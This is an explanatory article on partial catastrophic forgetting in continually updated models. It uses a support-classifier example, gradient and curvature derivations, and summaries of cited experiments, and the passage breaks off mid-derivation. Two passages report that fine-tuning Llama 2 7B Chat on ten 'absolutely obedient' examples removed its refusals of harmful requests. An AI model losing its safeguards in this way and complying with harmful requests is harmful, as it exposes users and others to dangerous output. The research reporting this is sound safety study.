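# Partial catastrophic forgetting in online-updated models, and why overall scores miss it

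## What is partial catastrophic forgetting?

Partial catastrophic forgetting occurs when further training makes a machine-learning model worse at some kinds of case, while it handles most others as well as before. Suppose a company uses a classifier to give each customer message one of a fixed set of labels, and trains it a little further every night on that day's messages. Most messages concern late deliveries and refunds, but about one in a thousand reports an overheating battery. At launch, the classifier sent four out of five of these battery reports to the safety team. Six months later, it sends fewer than half, and the others end up in the refunds queue. The share of all messages it labels correctly has risen slightly over the same period, so nobody has looked for a problem.

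Customers still describe hot batteries in the same words, but each night's training shifted the classifier's weights to suit other messages. Weights are the adjustable numbers that determine a neural network's output. A deployed model whose weights change repeatedly through training on new data is called an online-updated model.

### Origin of the idea

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of previously learned performance caused by training on new data. Two papers on neural networks as models of human memory, by McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and by Ratcliff (1990), showed that this loss can be severe. Researchers had expected it to be mild. Hinton and colleagues, for example, supposed in 1986 that the many small weight changes a network makes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*,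 2024).

McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two. According to French's (1999) review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the new ones, and to 1% five trials later. By the fifteenth trial, the network could not produce any of the old answers. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and they forgot the first pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" to distinguish the network's forgetting from people's.

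Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material when networks studied items one after another. He tried several variants of the network, including one that started with some memory already in place, but none prevented the loss.

The suspected cause was that the network uses one set of weights for every task. Sharing weights lets what the network learns from one example carry over to similar ones, but it also means that a change made for one example can damage the answer to another. When a training step on some cases harms performance on others, the harm is called interference. Limited capacity is a poor explanation because, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, the same network learns both tasks when they alternate during training. The problem also persisted beyond small networks, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*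 (2026) lists reports of it from image classification, reinforcement learning and large language models.

### What "partial" changes

In the early experiments, the second task completely replaced the first, so the network abruptly lost everything it had learned. A deployed model, however, mostly receives data similar to what it has already seen. For example, late deliveries appear in the data every night, so the classifier keeps training on them. Any forgetting should therefore be concentrated in cases that are rare or missing in the new data.

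*Finetuning is fine if calibrated* (2024) shows that forgetting can be selective in this way. Tu and colleagues took a classifier already trained on a set of classes and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on only some of them. Accuracy on the absent classes dropped drastically, which they treated as a case of catastrophic forgetting. Their set-up is harsher than the support classifier's because whole classes were missing from the new data, whereas battery reports are only scarce. The experiment shows that training on some classes can reduce accuracy on others, but not by how much when the others still appear occasionally.

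"Partial catastrophic forgetting" does not seem to be an established term, and it is slightly awkward because "catastrophic" originally meant sudden and nearly complete. Here it refers to forgetting caused by training on new data, whether or not the loss is sudden. The loss may build up over hundreds of updates. It may also be nearly complete for one kind of case while affecting only a small part of the model's work.

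A kind of case here means a subgroup, which is a set of cases that share a property, such as a language, a disease subtype or a class label. Subgroups can overlap. A battery complaint in Portuguese belongs to at least two, and the combination may be far scarcer than either. Common cases come from subgroups with a large share of the data, and rare cases come from subgroups with a small share. Researchers call these the head and the tail of the distribution. An online-updated model's training data come from daily use, so a subgroup that is rare in one is usually rare in the other. The shares can differ when people label only some of the cases. For example, if the company's staff label only messages that customers have appealed, a subgroup whose customers seldom appeal will be scarcer in the training data than in the inbox.

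### The update cycle

Updating a deployed model is a loop. New cases arrive, and after some delay so do their correct labels. A training program takes a batch of these cases, computes how far the model's current answers are from the labels (the loss), and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In symbols, one such step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

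where θ stands for the weights, B for the batch, L for the loss on that batch and η for the step size. After a few steps the engineers test the new version, release it if it passes, and begin again from its weights. The formula contains no term for any case outside the batch. If a step happens to spoil the answers to battery complaints, and the batch holds no battery complaints, the loss does not register the damage.

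One way to test inside the loop is to score every version of the model on labelled cases kept out of training. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes another, test-then-train evaluation, in which the model predicts the label of each arriving case, is scored when the true label comes in, and only then trains on the case. This uses data efficiently, but it tests a subgroup only when cases from that subgroup arrive. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that when a model changes with every new data point, each version can be validated only on the next data point.

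A model's risk of forgetting depends on how engineers update it. With online updates, they adjust the model in small steps soon after data arrive, and it typically trains on each example once. With periodic fine-tuning, they collect data for weeks or months, then run a longer round of training from the current weights. Both are forms of continual fine-tuning, in which each round of training starts from the weights left by the last. Anything the model forgets in one round therefore stays forgotten in the next unless later data restore it. In full retraining, engineers discard most or all of the current weights and train on the old and new data together. The new version may still fail on cases that its predecessor got right, but training on newer data has not overwritten anything, because the older cases were included throughout.

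Companies have often retrained models in full despite the expense. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) describes a common way to avoid forgetting, which is to store new examples and then retrain the whole network or only its last few layers. In 2024, van de Ven and colleagues reported that practitioners in industry still tend to retrain from scratch periodically, because training on new data alone does not work and continued training on old and new data together often gives disappointing results.

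Medical prediction models vary widely in how often they are updated. They are mostly regression equations, far simpler than neural networks. Jenkins and colleagues contrast EuroSCORE, a heart surgery risk score that went about 13 years before its second version, with QRISK, a cardiovascular risk model that its developers update yearly. Continuously updated models were rare in healthcare when they wrote. Some of the methods they review are designed to forget, by giving past data less weight at a set rate.

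Between training on new data alone and retraining on everything lies replay, the mixing of stored or original older examples into new training. In its usual form, the training program keeps a memory buffer of past cases, draws some of them at each step, and adds the loss on those cases to the loss on the new batch:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{current}} + L_{\text{replay}}$$

Replay gives older cases a term in the formula again. According to van de Ven and colleagues, a small amount can be enough, because learning something usually takes more training than retaining it. The buffer's contents then matter a good deal, since 1,000 messages drawn at random from the support inbox would include, on average, one battery report.

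### Measuring forgetting

The standard measure is the best past score on a set of cases minus the present score. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. Write a with subscripts l and j for the model's accuracy on task j after training round l. Forgetting of task j after round k is then

$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}$$

In their example, accuracy on a first task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four rounds of training, so forgetting is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An earlier measure started from the score directly after the task's own training, which gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and leaves out the improvement before the decline. A negative value means that later training helped. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) uses a version of their measure for language models with an updatable memory, where the memory changes rather than the weights.

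Chaudhry and colleagues define forgetting for a particular task "or label", and the definition extends easily to any subgroup. Measuring it requires a reference set, a fixed set of labelled cases that engineers keep out of training and use to test every version. Suppose the company's reference set includes 50 battery reports. The launch version gets 40 of them right (0.80), a version from the second month gets 42 (0.84), and the current one gets 23 (0.46). Forgetting for this subgroup is 0.84 − 0.46 = 0.38, regardless of how accuracy on other messages has changed. The same loss would barely lower an overall accuracy score that weights messages by their frequency.

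A relative measure of forgetting divides the loss by the starting score. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses one minus the ratio of the present score to the score just after training, so 1 means complete loss. For the battery reports, this is 1 − 0.46/0.80, or about 0.43. The choice between absolute and relative measures affects comparisons between subgroups. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 and a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 are equal in absolute terms, but the first removes a ninth of the original performance and the second a third. Rare subgroups often start with lower scores, so a relative measure tends to make their losses look larger compared with those of common subgroups. Anyone claiming that rare cases are forgotten more should therefore say which measure they used.

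Every measure of forgetting based on accuracy has limitations. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) objects that the standard measure can count simple confusion between similar classes as forgetting. If the company adds a label for faulty chargers, the classifier will assign it to some battery reports, and the measure will record a loss even though the classifier still separates both kinds of report from refunds. Accuracy can also hide differences in how much a model has forgotten. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) reports an experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 31 observations in which accuracy on a class was exactly 0%. Measures based on the model's full output still found very different degrees of forgetting among them. Using the best past score as the baseline favours lucky results, especially when the subgroup's test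 set is small or the engineers have tried many versions. Finally, a drop in the model's score does not prove that it has lost the knowledge.

### Losses with other causes

Performance on a subgroup can fall without any forgetting. Forgetting is most often confused with distribution shift, which is a change in the cases a model receives rather than in the model itself. EuroSCORE's equation stayed fixed, so no new training could have made it forget, but its predictions quickly went out of date because the results of heart surgery were improving. Cossu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In real drift, the correct answer for the same input changes, as when the company decides to send battery complaints to a new recall desk. In virtual drift, new or formerly scarce inputs arrive while the old answers remain correct. Under real drift, a model should lose its old behaviour, and the engineers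 need to relabel the reference set so that they don't mistake healthy adaptation for forgetting.

Shift and forgetting can also occur together, since a sudden change in the data can change the weights sharply, but forgetting does not require shift. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats forgetting as a property of the learner and tests for it by training a model on its own predictions. These contain nothing new to the model, so any consistent change in its behaviour counts as loss. Simple networks showed such loss even while the data distribution stayed constant, so a stable stream of data does not guarantee that a model will not forget. The result concerns a model's predictions as a whole and does not show whether the loss is greater for rare subgroups.

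You can tell shift from forgetting by running the current version and a saved copy of the old one on the same reference set. If the old version still succeeds where the current one fails, and the labels are still right, the model has gotten worse. If both do well on the reference set and badly on this week's messages, the messages have changed.

Cases the model never learned can look like forgotten ones when they suddenly become frequent. Cossu and colleagues describe a form of virtual drift in which the data concentrate on a region that was previously thinly represented, so the model had learned only a rough approximation of it. If the company starts selling scooters, a wave of scooter-battery complaints may expose a weakness the model already had at launch. The forgetting measure handles this correctly if someone tested the subgroup earlier, because there is no high past score from which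 to subtract the current one. If nobody did, engineers can run the test later on saved copies of the old weights.

Finally, the fault may lie in the serving software, the programs that carry a case to the model and its answer back. A new version of the message format might cut off long texts, or a table that turns output numbers into label names might be out of date. Running the released weights on the reference set outside the production system can test for this, and good scores there suggest that the software is at fault. Such faults can be as selective as forgetting. For example, a text encoding error that garbles only accented letters would ruin Portuguese messages but leave English ones intact, and in the production figures it would look like the loss of a rare subgroup.

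## Why does performance erode little by little, and is the knowledge really gone?

Every update moves the classifier's weights a little, and the effect on battery reports depends mostly on the direction of the move. The loss on those reports can fall, stay the same or rise, even when the batch contains none of them.

### The effect of one training step

A gradient lists, for every weight, how fast a loss rises as that weight increases. Write $g_{\text{new}}$ for the gradient of the loss on tonight's batch, and $g_{\text{old}}$ for the gradient of the loss on an old subgroup, such as battery reports. One training step then changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$. The step size η is also called the learning rate. If it is small, the loss on the old subgroup changes by about

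$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) calls it gradient similarity. A gradient's dot product with itself is never negative, so a small enough step does not raise the loss on its own batch. The same step can raise the loss on a subgroup outside the batch, because the dot product of the batch's gradient and the subgroup's gradient can be negative.

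Suppose the network had only two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of (2, 1) on battery reports. A batch of complaints about smoking chargers, with gradient (1, 1), gives a dot product of 3. The gradients are aligned, so training on this batch lowers the loss on battery reports by 0.03. A batch about late deliveries, with gradient (1, −2), gives a dot product of 0, so the gradients are unrelated and the loss stays about the same. A batch of refund requests for batteries ordered by mistake might have gradient (−1, 0), which gives a dot product of −2. The gradients are opposed, and the loss rises by 0.02. The refund requests raise the loss because they share words with the battery reports but need a different label.

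Many training programs update the model using a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one alone. According to *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026), the latest gradient from a new task may protect an old behaviour while the gradients accumulated earlier in the same training raise the loss on that behaviour. So checking tonight's batch for conflict with the battery reports would not be enough to show that the update is safe.

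Experiments with language models fit the idea that unrelated material does little harm. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts about invented places. When the places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", the models began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42", forgetting stayed near zero even with a million new facts, which is further evidence against limited capacity as the explanation. In a separate experiment on real facts, Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other questions it could already answer peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unfamiliar answers. Training on familiar facts alone caused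 no such decline.

### Curvature and repeated steps

The formula above treats the loss as a straight slope. A better approximation adds a second-order term:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 \; g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H_{\text{old}} \; g_{\text{new}}$$

Here $H_{\text{old}}$ is the curvature of the subgroup's loss, or how quickly the loss gradient changes as the weights move. The new term is half the squared weight change, weighted by this curvature. If the curvature is 10 in every direction, the late-delivery batch, which had no first-order effect, raises the loss on battery reports by 0.0025. If the engineers increase the learning rate tenfold, to 0.1, the loss rises by 0.25, a hundred times as much.

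So curvature matters when steps are large. It also matters when the first-order term is close to zero, as it is for a subgroup the model has learned thoroughly. At a minimum of the subgroup's loss, the gradient is zero, so no batch can conflict with it to first order. Any move from there still raises the loss or, at best, leaves it unchanged, and the curvature determines how much it rises.

The total effect of small moves away from such a minimum depends on their directions. Suppose one step raises the loss by c. If the curvature is constant, a hundred steps in the same direction raise it by 10,000c, and the hundredth step alone adds 199 times as much as the first. If the steps go in random directions, they partly cancel and the total is about 100c. Nightly training could resemble either case. A model that already fits the inbox mostly moves at random, because its gradients are largely noise,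 but a model that is adapting to a change in the inbox moves in the same direction night after night. The batches contain too few battery reports to pull it back often.

*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) credits both terms to a line of work going back to 2017, and adds that first-order forgetting vanishes if two tasks depend on entirely separate mechanisms in the model. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, finds that if the network's features stay frozen, interference accounts for forgetting exactly. In an ordinary deep network, the features change too, and the formulas hold only approximately and near the current weights.

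### Why the first losses look harmless

A classifier is correct as long as it scores the right label above every wrong one. The margin of a case is how far the right label's score exceeds the highest score among the wrong labels. If the margin falls from 3 to 0.01, the answer is still correct, so the decline doesn't affect accuracy.

In this constructed example, the margins of battery reports initially follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and each update lowers the mean by 0.1. The share of errors is the area under the curve below zero. The last column gives the expected number of errors in a reference set of 50 reports.

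| Updates | Mean margin | Errors | Expected errors among 50 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 15.9% | 7.9 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 50.0% | 25.0 |

The first update adds about 0.6 percentage points of errors and the twentieth about 4.0, although both shift the margins by the same amount. At first, few cases lie near zero, so few cross it. Later, the middle of the bell curve, where cases are most concentrated, reaches zero, so more cross. On 50 reports, the first update adds about a third of an error on average, so an engineer comparing each version with the previous one would probably see no change. The average margin falls by 0.1 with each update, and because every version is tested on the same 50 reports, that fall could be visible from the start.

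With a narrower spread, errors stay rare for longer and then rise faster. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, the model makes almost no errors at launch and only 2.3% after ten updates, but errors still reach 50% after twenty. A subgroup of near-identical cases could therefore seem safe for the first half of its decline.

Real margins do not fall in such a straight line. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) measured how the margins of individual facts respond to small changes in a language model's weights. In one set of experiments, they taught models 320 invented associations, chose 64 to protect, and then trained on 128 new ones. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, a first-order (linear) model's predictions of the effect of small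 weight changes had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the measured effect. Yet all five predictions of forgetting based on that linear model failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any used to check the linear model.

Su and Zhang's results support the idea that a wide margin protects a fact, provided the fact's sensitivity to weight changes stays fairly steady. They calculated how much a change in sensitivity during training could shift each margin, and compared this with the margin's distance from a boundary near zero. When the possible shift was smaller than that distance, the fact survived in all 44,976 checks, each of which followed one fact through one training run. Most of the other facts survived too, but every serious failure of the predictions occurred among them. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern only after seeing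 most of the data. Their runs also lasted only 40 or 80 steps and used plain gradient descent, so they are weak evidence about the effects of hundreds of nightly updates.

Over longer sequences, forgetting can start slowly and then speed up, as in the constructed example. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), cited by Su and Zhang, edited facts into language models one after another and found gradual forgetting followed by abrupt forgetting. Shrinking margins would produce that pattern, but other kinds of damage could too.

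### Continuous measures of forgetting

*The Gentle Collapse* tests six full-output measures, which are continuous like the margin. Anwar and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 in five stages of 20 classes each, replaying old photographs from a buffer of 2,000. They recorded each measure for every class after each pass through the training data. Some measures track the probability of the right label, and others track its rank among all labels. One measure, the confusion margin, equals 1 plus the probability of the right label minus the highest probability given to any label.

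The paper illustrates the idea with two models that both misclassify a picture. The first gives the right label a probability of 0.48 and a wrong one 0.49. The second gives the right label 0.05 and a wrong one 0.70. Accuracy is zero for both, but the confusion margins are 0.99 and 0.35. The first model is close to the right answer, so a small correction might restore it.

In the experiment, accuracy on the first 20 classes dropped to near zero within a few passes after the second stage began, while the confusion margin and the rank measure declined over many passes. At zero accuracy, the middle half of the confusion margins ranged from 0.32 to 0.50, and some reached 0.85. The rank measure had a median of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, but part of that may be an artefact, because after two stages the model has not yet trained on 60 of the 100 classes. A label that ranks last among the 40 trained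 classes but ahead of the other 60 still scores 0.61.

This evidence comes from classes whose accuracy had already collapsed, so it is of little use for catching slow erosion early. The constructed example needs measures that detect small declines while accuracy is still high, and the paper's abrupt changes of task leave little time to observe such declines. In another experiment, more relevant to monitoring, the researchers used each class's recent trend to decide which old classes to replay more often. With trends over only three passes, final accuracy was 34.8% using trends in accuracy and 41.1% using trends in a version of the rank measure. Ordinary loss did just as well as rank. A team that already logs the loss for each subgroup may therefore need no new measure to see a trend sooner.

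### When the loss is abrupt

New data can also destroy performance within a few dozen steps. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* shows that the damage depends heavily on what the new answers have in common. Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on biographies of 4,000 fictitious people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They randomly split the possible answers into two halves and gave the people in group A answers from one half and the people in group B answers from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people without replaying the old biographies.

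When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model's recall of both old groups declined slowly. When the answers came only from group B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A fell to 12% within about 50 steps. Recall of A then partly recovered, although group A never reappeared in the training data, before slowly declining again.

The derivation above helps explain the difference. All the biographies ask for the same attributes in similar sentences, so a change made for one person affects everyone. If every new answer lies in the same half, the early steps all push probability towards that half and their effects add up, whereas most of the pushes cancel if the answers lie in both halves. Abrupt loss in this experiment thus required new cases whose questions resembled the old ones but whose answers differed. The random identifiers of Kaplan and colleagues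 also differed from the old data, but they did almost no harm because they had too little in common with it.

Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper. In a second version of the transformer, with an extra type of layer, halving the learning rate left only a shallow dip. The curvature term grows with the square of the step, so one would expect something similar, but the paper's own theory assumes infinitely small steps and doesn't explain the effect. Fewer new people also made the collapse shallower.

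However, a low learning rate does not always prevent a drop in performance. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people at a learning rate of only 0.000005. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in 150 steps. At the start of the new training, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions.

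By analogy, nightly updates on an ordinary mix of messages should erode the support classifier's performance slowly. A product launch that brings in thousands of similar messages, all needing one new label, would be more likely to cause a sudden drop. None of these experiments tested a support classifier, so this is a guess about where to look first.

### Hidden knowledge and erased knowledge

A model that learned facts over tens of thousands of steps seems unlikely to lose nearly all of them in 150. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the facts were still in the weights but that the model had stopped using them to answer questions. They called this spurious forgetting, a loss of performance in which the knowledge remains and can be brought back.

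Earlier experiments with prompts support the same conclusion. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, summarise a hypothesis by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024): fine-tuning biases a model towards treating any prompt as one of the tasks in its fine-tuning data. When Kotha and colleagues made the prompts look less like that data, the old behaviour returned. Sun and colleagues (2025) later had similar success by adding partial explanations, and even meaningless suffixes, to the prompt. Rewording a prompt does not supply a missing fact, so if the model then answers correctly, that is good evidence that its weights still contain what it needs.

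Zheng and colleagues instead briefly retrained versions of their model saved throughout the new training. They retrained each version for a single pass on data about half of the people from the earlier training, then tested it on the other half. The retraining data included nothing about the people in the test, so it could restore the model's way of answering such questions but not the facts. Accuracy after retraining was close to 100% for versions saved during the first 150 steps and still 96% for the last version, which scored about 20% without retraining. The retrained versions were also scored more strictly, since the whole answer had to be right and not just its first token (a word or part of a word).

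They found a similar reversal in a chatbot, Llama 2 7B Chat. Its safety score, the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, started at 100%. It fell to 0% after training on ten examples that told the model to be absolutely obedient, and returned to about 99% after training on ten refusals. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the biographies provide, because refusing is a simple behaviour that a model might learn afresh from ten examples, whereas it cannot learn one person's birthplace from another's.

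#### What hides the old answers

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* examines what happens inside the network during such a loss. When the model's recall of group A's facts was at its lowest, 12%, the researchers compared each correct answer with only the other answers in group A's half. The correct answer still ranked first for 86% of the facts. The model was mostly ranking the new kind of answer above the correct one, and only rarely ranking another old answer above it.

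Palit and colleagues traced most of this to a common shift. Fine-tuning had moved the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers, while mostly preserving the differences between the facts. When the researchers subtracted this shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline came from smaller changes that differed from fact to fact and kept accumulating. Later training reversed part of the common shift, because it interfered with learning which new answer belonged to which new person, but nothing similar counteracted the fact-specific changes.

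*A Step Towards Forgetting* reports a related pattern in text classification with three families of language model. In every run, the models gave less and less total probability to the old labels, but they usually got better at telling those labels apart. Such a model might answer an old question with a label from the new task, yet choose correctly if restricted to the old labels.

The common shift also appears in a model trained on ordinary text, though less neatly. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and tracked its recall of 422 facts. The model recalled 87% of them at the start and 28% after 80 steps of fine-tuning on invented people. The researchers computed how each weight matrix had changed since the start and removed the strongest direction from each change. Recall rose to 77%. Removing a random direction of the same size left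 recall at 28%.

In a second run, on real products and their manufacturers, recall declined more slowly and never recovered on its own. By step 400 the model recalled 55% of the old facts, and the same edit raised this to 79%, so much of what looked like steady erosion was still reversible. However, the edit also reduced recall of the new facts from 100% to 66%. All of these results come from a single pretrained model, and the old and new facts had deliberately different answers.

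### Twenty facts, one update at a time

O'Neill and colleagues came closer to the conditions of online updating. They taught Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, twenty invented facts one after another, and merged each update into the weights before starting the next. One fact was that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, each update repeated the fact in two fixed formats. In the other, it used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The researchers then asked the model new questions about the facts and gave credit only for the exact conclusion each question required.

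After the twentieth update, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when every update used repeated statements, and 46% when every update used varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

A follow-up experiment tested separately how initial learning and later training affect whether a model retains a fact. The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others, choosing the training method for each stage independently. When they taught the ten later facts with repeated statements, accuracy on the first fact ended at 8% to 9%, however the model had learned it. When they used varied examples, it ended at 44% to 48%. Learning a fact well at the start gave it no clear protection, and whether the model retained it depended mainly on the later updates. Repeated statements also changed the weights more, so the varied examples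 may have helped partly by changing them less.

The researchers also tried to reduce interference by making each update's directions more nearly perpendicular to those of earlier updates. This cut the overlap by more than half, but accuracy on earlier facts was about the same, at 46.7% with the method and 44.4% without it. Based on the derivation, one possible reason is that harm to an old fact depends on how the new weight change lines up with that fact's current gradient, which can differ from the direction of the update that taught it. The overlap was also very small to begin with, so there may have been little to gain from reducing it.

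To see whether the model retained any trace of the facts it failed questions about, O'Neill and colleagues measured the log-probability it gave to a sentence stating each fact. Across three runs with repeated statements, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact at the end. In these cases, a median of 69% of the original increase in log-probability remained. Of the model's wrong answers, 68.8% contained material from a fact it had learned later. For example, when asked about the metal, it might bring up the subject of a more recent update.

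This suggests that newer facts were interfering with older ones that the model had not fully lost. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than a successful recovery, since they did not show that the forgotten answers could be recovered. Training on twenty similar sentences might also make any sentence of that sort more probable, whether or not the model had ever learned the fact in it. Some of the damage was more general. Even with varied examples, the average score on a small set of unrelated tests, including school mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

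### Testing whether knowledge is still there

Engineers can start testing a deployed model with the methods that leave its weights alone. For a language model, they can reword the prompt or restrict the answers to the old options. For a classifier, they can add a constant to its score for the battery label. If this sends most battery reports back to the safety team without also sending many refund requests, the model can still tell the two apart. If it sends both in equal measure, the model probably can't.

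Another option is a linear probe, a simple classifier that engineers train on the network's internal features while the network stays fixed. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* notes that such probes often solve old tasks on which the network's own outputs fail. Researchers call this shallow forgetting. In *Asymptotic analysis of shallow and deep forgetting in replay with Neural Collapse*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) contrast it with deep forgetting, in which the features themselves deteriorate.

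Brief retraining is harder to interpret for a subgroup than for a list of separate facts. Zheng and colleagues could rule out new learning because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. Battery reports resemble one another, so a classifier that trains on 25 of them will do better on the next 25 even if it had forgotten everything about them. A fairer test gives the same retraining to the deployed model and to a similar model that never learned about battery reports. If the deployed model improves much faster, it must have kept some of what it learned. A linear probe needs the same comparison, because it also learns from labelled examples.

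Engineers can show that a model still has the knowledge by recovering it. If they fail, the knowledge may still be there, because they may have chosen the wrong prompt or retrained for too short a time. Failure with several different methods makes it more likely that the knowledge is gone, but doesn't prove it.

### Why users are harmed either way

If tonight's version sends the customer's message about the overheating battery to the refunds queue, the safety team doesn't see it. It doesn't help the customer that a probe could have found the right label in the network's features. Chatbot users have much the same problem, because a wrong answer gives them no sign that a better one is available, and few would guess that an odd suffix might restore a correct answer. The chatbot that Zheng and colleagues trained to be obedient complied with harmful requests, even though ten examples were enough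 to make it refuse again.

Whether knowledge is hidden or erased matters mainly for repair. Engineers may be able to recover hidden knowledge with an adjusted score, a different prompt or a short round of training on a few old cases. Erased knowledge must be taught again with enough labelled examples, which are hard to collect for a rare subgroup. Waiting for the model to recover by itself is risky. OLMo's recall did not return after training on real products, and further updates can erase knowledge that was at first only hidden. In Palit and colleagues' simplified memory model, removing the shared part of the weight change restored every old fact at the lowest point of the collapse, but only 91% after about 1,000 steps.

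## Why would rare cases lose more than common ones?

Interference can damage any subgroup, but a common one soon gets more training examples, which repair the damage. Late-delivery complaints arrive all day, while about a thousand other messages go through training between one battery report and the next, and each may slightly worsen the model's handling of battery reports.

### The resting level

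The following model is a constructed illustration, not a description of a real system. A subgroup makes up a share p of the training stream, and the classifier has a skill s on it, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Each example from the subgroup closes a fraction r of the gap between s and 1. Every other example removes a fraction c of s. The average change per example is then

$$\Delta s = p\,r\,(1-s) - (1-p)\,c\,s$$

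Skill settles where the gain equals the loss. Setting Δs to zero and solving for s gives the resting level:

$$s^* = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)c}$$

With r = 0.1 and c = 0.0005, three subgroups of different sizes end up far apart.

| Share of the stream | Other examples between two of its own, on average | Skill lost over such a gap | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.2% | 0.98 |
| 1% | 99 | 4.8% | 0.67 |
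| 0.1% | 999 | 39% | 0.17 |

The resting level depends on r and c only through their ratio, which is 200 here. Dividing both by 100 leaves the last column unchanged and makes the decline 100 times slower, so the model can describe a loss over six months or over a day.

The starting skill doesn't appear in the formula. A launch version that had settled on the same mix of messages would already be at its resting level and, on average, would lose no more skill through nightly updates. The model can forget only if it starts above that level, which could happen if the engineers collected extra battery reports before launch. The resting level is 0.80 with 2% battery reports in the launch data but 0.17 with 0.1% in the nightly stream, so skill drifts from 0.80 down to 0.17. The experiments by O'Neill and colleagues are consistent with this, since what their model retained depended mainly on the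 later updates and not on how well it had first learned a fact.

The most important assumption is that c, the interference per message, is the same whichever subgroup is harmed and whichever message causes the harm. This is false in practice, since complaints about smoking chargers improve performance on battery reports and some refund requests reduce it. The assumption is useful because it means the differences in the table come entirely from each subgroup's share of messages. If battery reports suffered only a fiftieth as much interference per message, they would settle at 0.91, well above the 1% subgroup. The model also assumes that messages arrive in random order, that the shares stay constant, that each new example teaches as much as the last, and that training on one subgroup never improves performance on another.

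*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a theoretical analysis of a single-layer transformer. The model's weights approach a point set by how often facts appear in the training text, then fluctuate around it. If the model trains only on new text, that point depends only on the new text, and the old facts eventually disappear. Penalising changes to important weights slows the approach but does not change the end point. Replay moves the end point because it changes the mix of training text. In tests on Pythia-160M, a small language model with several layers, such a penalty slowed forgetting at first but did not change the final result. The analysis compares old facts with new ones, not rare with common, so it supports the idea of a resting level but not the formula above.

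### Common cases dominate the average gradient

A training step follows the average gradient over its batch. If battery reports have share p, with an average gradient $g_{\text{rare}}$, and all other messages have an average gradient $g_{\text{rest}}$, the first-order effect of a step on the loss for battery reports is

$$\Delta L_{\text{rare}} \approx -\eta\left[\,p\,\lVert g_{\text{rare}}\rVert^2 + (1-p)\; g_{\text{rare}}\cdot g_{\text{rest}}\right]$$

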